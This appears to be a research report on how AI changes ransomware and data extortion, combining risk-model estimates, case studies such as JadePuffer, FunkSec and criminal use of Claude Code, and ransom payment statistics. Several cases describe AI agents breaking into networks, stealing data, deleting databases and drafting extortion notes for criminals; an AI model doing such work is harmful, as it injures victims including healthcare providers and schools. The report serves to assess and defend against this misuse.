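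The data theft model covers attacks by one to three people with about $10,000, who buy logins, steal data and threaten to publish it. One real example is the breach of the school software company PowerSchool, which a 19-year-old confessed to. In the model, the AI of autumn 2025 didn't improve these attackers' chance of success, but it increased the number of attacks more than in any other scenario except phishing. For this kind of crime, the estimates support the view that AI will bring more attacks rather than more successful ones.

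Estimated harm rose with the AI of autumn 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, all except ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, and human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine. In the models, neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

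### People expected more harm than the simulated experts did

For small-firm ransomware, the human panel and the experts simulated by Claude gave similar estimates of the chance of completing each step, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack. As a result, the human panel expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

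The human average also depends heavily on extreme outcomes. At least three-quarters of the panel's simulated results were below it, and a typical result would be much lower.

The quantities were so hard to estimate because the workshop experts disagreed about who would join and who would get paid, broadly the same questions that divide the wider debate. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to becoming an affiliate, and pointed out that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with leaked ransomware, but this drew the objection that a gang without a known name can't make a credible threat. Several thought that ransom payment depends mostly on the victim's policies and on professional negotiators, and that AI would not outmatch those negotiators.

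They also disagreed about how much AI would help attackers move through a victim's network, the task for which skilled people were scarce. Some doubted that AI could do better than experienced criminals already did, while others thought that automating hours of human work would help a lot. The simulated experts' answers mostly matched the doubters' view, on the grounds that no AI, however capable, can overcome a well-divided network. That claim now looks too confident, since the best agents have taken over AISI's hardened range, which had separate domains but no security team.

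### When gains stop multiplying

The formula assumes that twice as many break-ins lead to twice as many ransoms. That fails if a gang runs out of something else, such as negotiators. Suppose a gang breaks into 100 companies a year and has enough staff to negotiate with 120. AI raises its attempts 1.5 times and its success rate 1.3 times, as in the first illustration, so it now breaks into 195 companies. It can still negotiate with only 120. Where the formula used the number of break-ins, it now needs the smaller of two numbers:

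cases negotiated = min(break-ins, negotiating capacity)

If each case brings in 1.1 times as much, the gang's income rises to 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times its original level, instead of the 2.1 times the formula predicts. If there are also 1.2 times as many gangs, all with the same limit, total ransoms rise to about 1.6 times their original level, instead of 2.6 times.

The shortage of negotiators does much less to protect victims. The other 75 companies still have to rebuild their systems, and recovery makes up about four-fifths of the harm in the small-firm baseline. If recovery costs per attack also rise by a factor of 1.1, total harm still rises by a factor of about 2.4. AI's effect could therefore look small when measured by ransom payments, even if total harm more than doubled.

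Attackers and defenders also react to results. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's plainer account of the method, on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Fabien argued that the number of attacks might rise sharply once attacking became very profitable, and that further attacks would bring in less as victims improved their defences and the easiest targets ran out. SaferAI's researchers agreed that treating the factors as independent is limiting. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse.

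Differences in attackers' skill can distort the calculation even if nobody reacts to anything. Suppose half of all gangs complete each of five steps 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The overall rate of completing all five steps is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.4⁵, which is 16.9%. Using the average first-step success rate of 60% for every step gives only 7.8%, because it ignores the fact that most of the gangs that complete the early steps are skilled. This error is as large as AI's whole effect in the earlier example. Murray and colleagues tried to avoid it by asking experts for the chance of completing each step given success in the one before. Experts must then picture a more skilled group of attackers at every step, which is hard.

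The method has the most trouble with novices. The small-firm model starts with gangs that can already carry out the attack, so a novice who succeeded with an agent would have to count as an extra attacker. If no novices carried out such attacks before, the baseline is zero and the change can't be expressed as a multiple of it, so experts would have to guess the new number directly. The researchers give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant, but the problem also applies to novices attempting ransomware on the scale of a ten-person gang.

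### Full access and out-of-date scores

All nine risk models assume that attackers can use everything an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues justify this because determined criminals could still get around safeguards in 2025. They suggest that later versions multiply by the chance of getting unrestricted access. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since gangs would still attack without AI. If AI multiplies harm 2.6 times but only half the attackers can get unrestricted access, total harm rises to about 1.8 times what it would be without AI.

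The models also leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI sooner than defenders do. Leaving out new defences and assuming full access both raise the estimates.

Out-of-date scores, on the other hand, tend to make the estimates too low. For the AI of autumn 2025, the researchers used a Claude Sonnet 4.5 that solved about half of Cybench and an agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview had reached about the maximum score on Cybench, so the last column of the table is now a better guide than the middle one, at least for the factors that depend on Cybench. But the method gives any two models that solve every task the same estimate of harm, even if only one of them can take over hardened networks.

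SaferAI's researchers told Fabien that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation. They plan to add cyber ranges, records of what AI agents did during tests, and reports of real incidents. Ranges would clearly improve the estimates for ransomware, because an attack takes many linked steps.

### Why the exact numbers are not for decisions

Murray and colleagues call their exact figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. Their baseline data are scarce and often contradictory, because attackers seldom disclose failures and victims often hide attacks. Using AI models as estimators is also still experimental. The researchers consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Comparisons also need care when a narrower range can turn a rise into a fall, as probably happened with large-firm ransomware.

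Fabien doubted that the method works better than describing a new model to experts and asking how much yearly damage they expect. Experts who answer that question can take into account profits, defences and possible government action. He argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but would disagree about the total, the formula hides their disagreement. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total doesn't show where the harm comes from. They didn't know whether the gain in accuracy remains after the answers are multiplied together, and said they would like to try both approaches.

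Fabien's objection seems right about the total, because a fixed formula can't account for how criminals will react to easy money. Splitting up the problem still helped in the one scenario that people estimated. It showed that the human and simulated experts nearly agreed about the steps of an attack and disagreed mainly about how many attacks there would be and how much each would cost.

SaferAI bases its case for publishing rough numbers on a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that the catastrophic failures that had worried regulators contributed less to the risk than seemingly minor events, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with events of this kind. The comparison is limited because ransomware attacks, unlike reactor failures, can become more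 frequent when they become more profitable.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model needs revising. A predicted twofold or threefold rise would be much harder to check, because a change that size could happen without any help from AI. In surveys that the researchers used for their baseline, the average ransom payment rose 2.6 times in one year and halved in another.

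## What documented attacks show about the AI's share of the work

SaferAI's researchers want to supplement benchmarks with reports of real incidents, because benchmarks don't show risk modellers what criminals actually do with AI. Companies have published several such reports since late 2024. In the earliest, AI mainly helped criminals write malware. In later ones, it also did much of the hands-on work inside victims' networks, for which skilled attackers were scarce. The reports give much weaker evidence on whether the criminals needed that help, and none of the cases below clearly shows a novice using AI to complete an attack and get paid.

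### AI that wrote the ransomware

FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, listed more than 85 victims on its leak site that December, the most of any group. Its members seem to have been beginners. One of its main promoters asked on a criminal forum what hackers do with leaked data. Another posted screenshots that gave away his location and left them up after an associate warned him.

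*FunkSec* (2025), from the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, concludes that AI probably helped an inexperienced author in Algeria write the FunkSec group's ransomware. The group's code had detailed comments in perfect English, although members wrote very basic English elsewhere. They also said publicly that they used AI, and they released a chatbot for criminals. New versions of the ransomware came out days apart, and only three antivirus engines detected one of them when it first appeared. The program was also clumsy, repeating operations for no apparent reason and calling one function five times where a typical program would call it once.

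The victim count is much less reliable than the evidence of AI use. Some of the data that FunkSec published came from older leaks by political hackers, so a name on its site doesn't prove that the group attacked that organization. FunkSec sometimes demanded as little as $10,000. Even if all 85 claimed victims had each paid that much, the group would have collected $850,000, less than twice the median payment in Palo Alto Networks' 2025 cases.

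Check Point Research found evidence that AI helped FunkSec with its tools, but none that AI broke into networks for the group. AI may have let FunkSec's members create their own product without paying a developer, and update it quickly. That helped them get noticed, which Check Point Research thinks was their main aim.

The UK-based ransomware seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report had similar help. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and also offered a kit for managing victims and a tool for hiding malware from antivirus software.

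Anthropic's judgment that the seller depended on Claude carries some weight, because a provider can read a criminal's requests, which are better evidence of skill than the finished product. But someone can rely on AI and still be able to work without it. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Someone who saw only how much code Claude wrote might have taken either of them for a novice.

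If Anthropic is right about the seller, AI let someone without the usual training develop ransomware. The case is decent evidence that AI can replace a programmer. Anthropic found advertisements but reports no buyers, victims or ransoms, so the case provides almost no evidence about how many more attacks resulted.

### The operator behind 17 extortions

The other Anthropic case, in which one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, is more relevant to the scarce part of an attack. The agent looked for ways into the victims' networks, worked inside them and extracted data. It then studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned the regulations each victim might have broken. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

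It isn't clear how skilled the operator was. The operator gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, including a seven-step checklist for each new network. Anthropic describes the file as only a guide and emphasises that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Someone who can write a checklist like that probably knows how an attack works, though the operator could have got it from another criminal or from an AI model. The file fits Jacob Klein's description of a "sophisticated actor" better than it fits the report's phrase "instant expertise".

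If so, the operator gained mostly in labour, which could still mean a large increase in attempts per attacker.

Anthropic gave less evidence about the outcome. It wrote that the operation "potentially" affected the 17 organisations. It reported ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000, though its summary includes some demands above $500,000. It gave no figure for ransoms paid. The prompts and ransom notes printed in the report are simulations, so outsiders can't use them to judge the operator's skill for themselves.

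### Who ran JadePuffer?

In the JadePuffer case, the agent seems to have worked with less supervision. Clark (2026) directs threat research at Sysdig, the cloud security company that published his account, *JADEPUFFER*. He calls the attack "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model.

The agent entered through an internet-facing server with a known flaw, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used it to attack a separate database server, the real target. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. The agent issued more than 600 distinct pieces of code over the operation.

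Clark gives four reasons to think an agent was in control. The code was full of explanations of what each step was for, including remarks about which databases were most valuable. The attacker corrected mistakes quickly and specifically, once going from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. It also understood and acted on ordinary written text it found on the first server, in sessions weeks apart. Finally, the payment address looked like something a model might have copied from its training data.

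The corrections and the response to the text are the best evidence. A person could have asked a chatbot for heavily commented code and pasted it in, but 31 seconds leaves little time to read an error, ask for help and send the result. A conventional script can be that fast, but it can't diagnose a failure that its author didn't foresee. The payment address is weak evidence, and Clark leaves open how to explain it.

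Clark calls the text on the first server "planted", and the server still had the same flaw when the operator returned later. That suggests the server was a decoy set up to observe attackers, though Clark doesn't say so. A decoy would explain why Sysdig has such a detailed record of the agent's commands. Sysdig knows about the attack on the database server from what it captured on the first server.

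Describing the attack as "end-to-end" needs some qualification. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim, "set up and pointed the operation", and provided the servers behind it. Lyne and MacColl made the same point in their RUSI commentary and concluded that the attack wasn't automated from end to end.

Much of this disagreement is about where an attack begins and ends. Clark's description is fair if an attack runs from the break-in to the ransom note, since the agent apparently chose and carried out the steps between them. Lyne and MacColl are right if it starts with picking a victim and ends with spending the money. An ordinary criminal would care about that whole process, but most of the technical work falls between the break-in and the ransom note.

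Lyne and MacColl also wrote that a person was "overseeing attacks at every stage", which goes further than anything Clark said. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or how the operator had configured it, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was watching. The way the attack ended suggests nobody was watching very closely.

The agent connected to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, and where that password came from matters more than the choice of words. Clark's original post says its origin is unknown. CyberScoop's article treats this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, and IT Pro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark as saying that a human found it. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, infers that the attacker probably knew something about the target beforehand.

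If a person supplied the password, the agent started with one of the most valuable things in the attack. That wouldn't rule out an ordinary attacker, since criminals can buy stolen logins cheaply. But JadePuffer would then be better evidence that an agent can exploit access it is given than that it can get into a chosen company by itself.

Some accounts left out the human operator altogether. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident database, describes the attack as happening "without human intervention", though the OECD warns that such entries aren't its official view. Trend Micro, a security company, wrote that nobody had picked the target, which contradicts Clark. Aaron Walton of Expel complained about this in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, pointing out that people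 were using the name JadePuffer for the agent when Sysdig had given it to the operator. Someone who counts incidents from summaries like these will overstate how much the AI did alone.

### The botched ransom and the second attempt

JadePuffer's agent damaged its victim but gave it little reason to pay. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. A comment in the agent's code mentioned a backup of the deleted databases on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of one.

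The payment address is an example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet that had received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions and forwarded every deposit immediately. Clark therefore considers whether the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects money sent there by mistake or is controlled by the operator.

Trend Micro concluded that the attack couldn't have produced a payout, but that is true only if the wallet belonged to someone other than the attacker, which Sysdig couldn't establish. A victim who paid would have got nothing back, whoever owned the wallet.

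Walton sees these mistakes as signs of an amateur. They also make close supervision at every stage unlikely. But the operator provided the servers and chose a target, so may not have been a complete novice. An attack by a moderately skilled person who delegated carelessly would look much the same to the victim.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, describes a second attack by the same operator through the same server, this time with ransomware built to target companies' AI models and training data. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. The new ransomware protected its encryption key in a way that let the operator recover it later. Its ransom note told victims to write for payment instructions, so payment no longer depended on the doubtful Bitcoin address.

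Sysdig linked the two attacks mainly because both ransom notes gave the same contact email. The address was public by then, so a copycat could have used it, but an extortionist has little reason to send victims to an inbox that someone else reads.

So the two mistakes that had made JadePuffer look harmless to many observers lasted only a few weeks. Sysdig again saw no data theft, and it reported no payment. It also couldn't establish who had fixed the mistakes. The operator may have written the new ransomware, with or without AI, or got it from another criminal. If it came from someone else, JadePuffer would show how an attacker can combine an agent's ability to break in with tools from the existing criminal market.

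### AI in the middle of a conventional attack

The 3AM case involves a more established kind of criminal. *3AM Hits European Schools*, published on 3 November 2026, reports Baciu's investigation of the case for the security company Bitdefender. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of schools in the UK and used ordinary Windows tools to reach others.

Baciu divides attacks involving AI into three kinds. In an "AI-generated" attack, a model writes the malware. In an "AI-assisted" attack, skilled people use AI to build their tools faster. In an "AI-operated" attack, the AI chooses commands, reads the results and adjusts. The 3AM attack didn't fit neatly into any of them, because a person seemed to do some of the work and an agent the rest.

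His main evidence is timing. Across nine retries of failed commands, the next attempt came after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, as you'd expect if a person was reading the results and deciding what to do next. The commands also had neatly labelled output and numbered revisions, and they contained a mistake about the schools' backup software that a model might make when writing from memory.

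Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, summarised the division of labour as a person picking objectives and an agent handling repetitive work and retries. This seems the most likely reading, but nine retries are a small sample. Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying text between the model and the schools' network.

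The possibility that the affiliate was pasting errors into a chatbot is harder to rule out here than in the JadePuffer case. JadePuffer's attempts to fix its failed login were 12 and 19 seconds apart, while the gaps here were 40 to 101 seconds, plausibly long enough for someone to paste in an error and return with an answer. If that happened, the affiliate was using a chatbot in the usual sense, though a very capable one.

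The attacker had to connect the schools' separate networks, which meant getting many settings right in the correct order and working out why the connection failed. Baciu thinks this kind of work suits a language model, though he calls that an interpretation, not a finding. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of AI apparently helping an established ransomware operation with the part of its work that requires scarce skills.

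The attack on the schools doesn't show a novice gaining that ability, because an affiliate already has working ransomware and a connection to a gang. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* describes another 3AM attack, in which the criminals researched particular employees and phoned them pretending to be the help desk. People associated with the group could therefore run elaborate attacks by conventional means, though the affiliate who attacked the schools may have been less capable.

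The case fits Yu and colleagues' trial, in which an agent helped professional testers reach a company's internal network. In both, AI seems to have helped people who already knew roughly what they were doing. This is some evidence that experienced attackers gain a lot from AI, but we can't tell from a single affiliate whether they gain more than novices.

### What would have happened without AI

A detailed case can show what an AI agent did in a real attack, but it seldom shows how much the agent helped the attacker, because nobody sees the same criminal attack the same victim without AI.

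Even a perfect measurement of an agent's share of the work wouldn't show how many break-ins the AI added. Suppose investigators confirm 100 break-ins in which an agent did most of the work. If 90 of those attackers would have got in anyway, the AI added 10 break-ins; if only 20 would have, it added 80. The agent's share of the work would be the same in both cases, and the traces on the victims' computers could be too.

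Clark skips this step in concluding that ransomware "is no longer a craft for the highly skilled." JadePuffer shows that an agent can carry out a sequence of tasks that used to take skill. But to know that the agent let this operator do more than their own skills allowed, Sysdig would have to know what the operator could do alone, and it knew very little about the person.

An attacker's record before and after adopting an AI agent can help show whether the agent made a difference. If an affiliate had failed for two years to get beyond the first machine, then began taking over whole networks after adopting an agent, that would be fairly good evidence of uplift, although the affiliate might also have become more skilled or found a better partner. None of the five accounts includes such a record. FunkSec and JadePuffer had no known connection to established ransomware groups, so there was little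 history to compare.

Account bans could also show how much attackers depend on AI. A ban takes the AI away from one attacker at a known time, and an attacker who then stops was probably more dependent on it than one who carries on. Anthropic banned the accounts in both of its August 2025 cases but didn't report what the operators did next. Continued attacks alone wouldn't show that they could manage without AI, because they may have moved to another model.

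It is easier to judge what the AI replaced. It replaced ransomware that FunkSec's members and the UK seller's customers could have rented cheaply. In the extortion of 17 organisations and the attacks on schools, it replaced hours of skilled work, which cost much more. The last two cases are therefore more likely to involve large uplift, even though the operators in the first two were more obviously inexperienced.

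### What providers and investigators can each see

A provider such as Anthropic can see what a criminal asks for, where they get stuck and how the model responds, but it can't necessarily tell whether a stolen password worked, whether a claimed victim was real or whether anyone paid. It also sees only activity on its own models. The hacker who broke into about 100 companies in autumn 2026 combined Claude Code with DeepSeek's models, so no single provider would have had the whole record.

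In their investigations, Sysdig and Bitdefender recorded what the attackers' commands did and when, but had to infer from timing and style that a model had written them. They couldn't read the attackers' instructions to the model, so they couldn't judge how good those instructions were. This seriously limits what their evidence can show about how much skill the operator contributed.

Neither side has a representative sample. Anthropic's study covered 832 accounts and 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. Anthropic chose banned users about whom it had enough detail, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. People who gave Claude more of the work presumably left more detail, so the study may exaggerate how much a typical criminal relied on Claude.

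Investigators recognise AI by signs such as long comments and fast, specific corrections. They will miss attacks that lack these signs, and they may mistake some well-written conventional software for a model's work. Companies also tend to publish unusual cases. Clark presented JadePuffer as the first documented case of agentic ransomware, and Baciu presented the 3AM attack as the first of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated. Companies rarely write about beginners who try an agent and give up.

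PromptLocker, AI ransomware that selected, copied and encrypted files, turned out to be a New York University research project, Tom's Hardware reported. Its creators estimated that the AI cost about $0.70 per attack. The project is useful evidence of what AI ransomware can do and what it costs to run, but it doesn't show what criminals were doing.

Newer cases from providers haven't removed these limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include breaches by people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a data extortion group, and a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates for writing attack code. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. That is hard to judge. The undergraduates, for example, didn't have a state agency's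 resources, as far as the summary indicates, but students who set up such a workshop may be unusually talented.

Combining the provider's and the victim's records would help a great deal. A provider could match an attacker's prompts to the commands run on a victim's network, and the victim could add whether it paid. Anthropic shared technical details of the 17-victim campaign with partners to help them block similar attacks, but none of the five public accounts combines records of the prompts, the intrusion and any payment.

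| Case | Operator's apparent skill | What AI did | What people did | Known outcome | Who reported it, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, late 2024 | Low | Probably helped write the ransomware and other tools | Ran the group, its publicity and its leak site | Over 85 claimed victims, some of them doubtful | Check Point Research, from malware, forum posts and the group's claims |
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Unclear, probably more than a novice's | Broke in, stole and sorted data, set demands and wrote notes | Set the aim and supplied preferred methods | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; no payments reported | Anthropic, from use of its own model |
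| UK ransomware seller, 2025 | Low, judging by requests to Claude | Wrote and repaired the malware | Directed the work and advertised it | Packages on sale at $400 to $1,200; no victims reported | Anthropic, from use of its own model and forum advertisements |
| JadePuffer, June and July 2026 | Unclear | Ran the first attack from break-in to ransom note | Chose the victim and provided servers, possibly also a password | Unrecoverable records, then a second attack with better ransomware; no payments reported | Clark, from commands captured on a server |
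| 3AM, autumn 2026 | An affiliate, so probably not a novice | Apparently wrote commands and retried failures | Apparently chose the objectives | Attacker spread from one group of schools to others | Baciu, from commands and their timing |

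## Whether more break-ins lead to more paid ransoms

Extortionists are hitting more victims without earning proportionally more. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. This pattern fits the argument by Lyne and MacColl, writing for RUSI, that access to victims was never the constraint.

A gang can fail to collect because it has too few people to deal with its victims, or because the victims refuse to pay. AI can do the work of missing staff, but it's less clear that AI can persuade victims to pay. Refusals seem to have cost extortionists more than short staffing has.

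### Break-ins that earned nothing

Some of the most successful AI-assisted hackers outside the gangs seem to have earned little or nothing. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records, and attributes the attack to a small group. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) instead describes a single operator who was after money. Uren also describes one hacker, who struggled to profit.

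The other case is stronger evidence than JadePuffer that an agent can get a low-skilled person into real companies, because researchers could read the attacker's instructions. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from an attacker who had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least 14 companies. He had asked Claude to edit his CV, and they believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that his instructions were often vague and that Claude supplied much of the technical work.

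Claude also estimated what the stolen data was worth, and the attacker eventually got a list of ways to make money from it, including extortion. Most of the agents' few refusals came at this stage. Nothing in the logs shows that he made any money, though he could have negotiated or sold data elsewhere. He doesn't seem to have had a buyer or a plan when he broke in.

Other newcomers have similar trouble. The consultancy S-RM found that inexperienced groups set unrealistic deadlines or published data too early, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). A victim who might have paid to keep the data secret can no longer do so once it is published.

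A hacker who can't negotiate a ransom can leave that to a partner. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes TeamPCP, a group that stole login credentials through software suppliers and worked with ransomware affiliates to profit from the stolen credentials. So a newcomer who uses AI to break in but can't collect a ransom may still add to the number paid by supplying access to a gang that can.

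### Cl0p's unpaid victims

Cl0p is Lyne and MacColl's example of a gang with more victims than it could handle. It has repeatedly bought a way to exploit an unknown flaw in widely used business software, stolen data from as many organisations as it could, and then tried to extort each of them without encrypting anything.

Coveware, an extortion response firm, has estimated how many victims paid in each campaign. The first three columns below come from its *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), and the last is the product of their figures.

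| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied number who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | Unknown, probably few |

More break-ins led to more paid ransoms across two of Cl0p's campaigns, but not in proportion. The MOVEit campaign had about 20 times as many victims as the GoAnywhere campaign, but only about two and a half times as many victims paid.

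A shortage of negotiators could explain the MOVEit result, but not easily the Cleo one. Cl0p had collected from perhaps 50 organisations the year before, so it had the staff to collect from more than a handful. Coveware points out that the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive. In 2025, Cl0p stole more sensitive data through Oracle's business software, and most victims couldn't work out what it had taken. Those were nearly ideal conditions for extortion, yet few victims even replied.

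Companies have learned that paying to suppress stolen data doesn't remove their duty to report the breach or do much to prevent lawsuits. Coveware's percentages cover only its own cases, and it generally advises planning not to pay, so other victims may have paid more often. But its clients paid Cl0p much more often in 2021 than later, so that bias probably doesn't explain the decline.

### When access did pay

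The income of another gang, Akira, depended heavily on access to companies' networks. GuidePoint Security used payment records from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs to identify 78 payments to Akira in the first half of 2025, worth more than $42 million. In the first half of 2026 it found 39, worth $8.7 million. Akira had stolen logins in bulk through a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access devices, and it kept using them after companies had installed the patch. The gang found nothing comparable in 2026.

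GuidePoint Security concludes that access determines the volume of payments in the short term, which is nearly the opposite of Lyne and MacColl's view. Some of the drop may be due to recent payments that nobody has traced yet. But untraced payments should affect the totals for other gangs too, and payments to the Qilin gang fell by only about a quarter over the same period.

Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) found that Akira demanded fairly small ransoms but that an above-average share of its victims paid. Encryption probably explains why Akira's victims paid more often than Cl0p's. Akira's victims needed their systems back, while Cl0p's were paying to keep stolen data from being published.

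GuidePoint's negotiators find that victims mostly pay when attackers have destroyed their backups and they have no other way to recover. Destroying backups takes skill at working inside a network, which ordinary attackers lack. An agent that supplied this skill could therefore raise both the number of break-ins and the share of victims who pay.

### Reading the stolen files

AI can also help a gang work out what it has stolen. During one negotiation, FulcrumSec explained in detail how to match customers' identities across a victim's databases. GuidePoint Security's analysts inferred that a language model had worked this out, because it seemed beyond the group's usual ability and too quick for people who didn't know the databases.

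The group's own statements support this. According to Uren, FulcrumSec told the website DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had analysed private AI models the group took from the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. After breaching the technology company Avnet in 2025, the group claimed that it had used ChatGPT to summarise the stolen data and had charged the cost to Avnet's OpenAI account.

Gangs commonly set a ransom by looking up the victim in a business directory, but FulcrumSec justifies its price by what it has stolen. It said the 1.3 terabytes of files it took from Novo Nordisk could save a competitor three to five years of work, and it first demanded $25 million. Uren does not report a payment, so the case shows how AI can support a large demand, but not that the victim will accept it.

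DragonForce, a more established group, has told victims that it employs lawyers, implying that it knows what a leak would cost them. GuidePoint Security thinks the "lawyer" is a language model, though it gives less evidence for this than in the FulcrumSec case. Gangs made legal threats before they had AI. LockBit, for example, threatened Royal Mail while misunderstanding its position. A model could make such threats sound better informed, whether or not they are correct.

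Arete (2026), an incident response company, also saw attackers use AI to analyse stolen data faster in the first quarter of 2026, so the practice probably extends beyond one or two groups. None of these companies compared ransoms with and without AI, but even a modest effect would matter. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of Coveware's cases involving only data theft ended in payment, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) by Veeam, which owns Coveware. If AI raised that to 20%, attackers would collect a third more ransoms from the same number of break-ins.

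AI can't make a thief's promise to delete stolen data more reliable. LockBit kept data from victims who had paid. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, and a second criminal group threatened Klue's customers after Icarus had reportedly received a ransom. Leaked internal chats from another gang, Silent Ransom Group, then identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). AI may convince a victim that the stolen files are valuable, but the victim still has good reason to doubt that paying will protect them.

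Leak Bazaar, the criminal marketplace for stolen data, could let a gang earn something from the large majority of victims who refuse to pay, if other criminals will buy the files. AI could help find the files worth selling. A lone hacker with data from 14 companies could in principle use the same market. RUSI's commentary gives no sales figures and says only that such platforms could become significant if they last. Leak Bazaar is therefore better evidence of what criminals hope to sell than of what they earn.

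### Attack more often, or charge more

When more victims refuse to pay, extortionists can look for more victims or try to get more from each one. Uren sees the first strategy in FortiBleed, an AI-driven hacking campaign in June 2026 linked to the INC and Lynx gangs. The campaign collected logins that were then used for data extortion. He sees the second strategy in FulcrumSec's negotiations.

The first strategy requires many more break-ins. The share of Coveware's cases that ended in payment fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026. A gang whose payment rate fell by the same proportion would have needed 1.9 times as many victims to collect the same number of ransoms. The strategy could still be profitable if agents make break-ins cheap enough.

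Qilin's results suggest that more attacks don't always bring in more ransom money. Its leak site listed 659 victims in the first half of 2026, twice the 326 listed a year earlier, but the payments that GuidePoint Security could identify fell from 65 to 43. The average payment rose only from $413,000 to $463,000, so the total fell from $26.8 million to $19.9 million. GuidePoint suspects that many of the attacks did too little damage to force a payment, perhaps because Qilin accepts less experienced affiliates. GuidePoint doesn't attribute the extra attacks to AI, but beginners using AI could easily produce the same pattern.

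The second strategy can work very well, and it doesn't require AI. Silent Ransom Group targeted law firms, whose clients' secrets are unusually sensitive. It tricked employees by phone and sometimes sent people into the offices posing as IT staff. Its large ransoms helped push the average payment up 176% in one quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Only part of a FulcrumSec ransom can therefore be credited to AI, because a gang can also get leverage by choosing its victims carefully.

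INC and FulcrumSec entered Coveware's ranking of the most common attackers in the third quarter of 2026, with 5% and 4% of cases respectively. Either strategy can apparently keep a group busy, but the ranking doesn't show which earns more.

### How many victims pay, and how much

The long decline in the share who pay began well before AI agents. Annual averages from Veeam fall from 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. The latest figures depend heavily on whose victims they cover:

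| Source and period | Victims covered | Share who paid | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Slightly over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1.03 million |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations it handled | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% | Not comparable |
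| Chainalysis, 2025 | Ransomware victims worldwide | 29% | Total $820 million |

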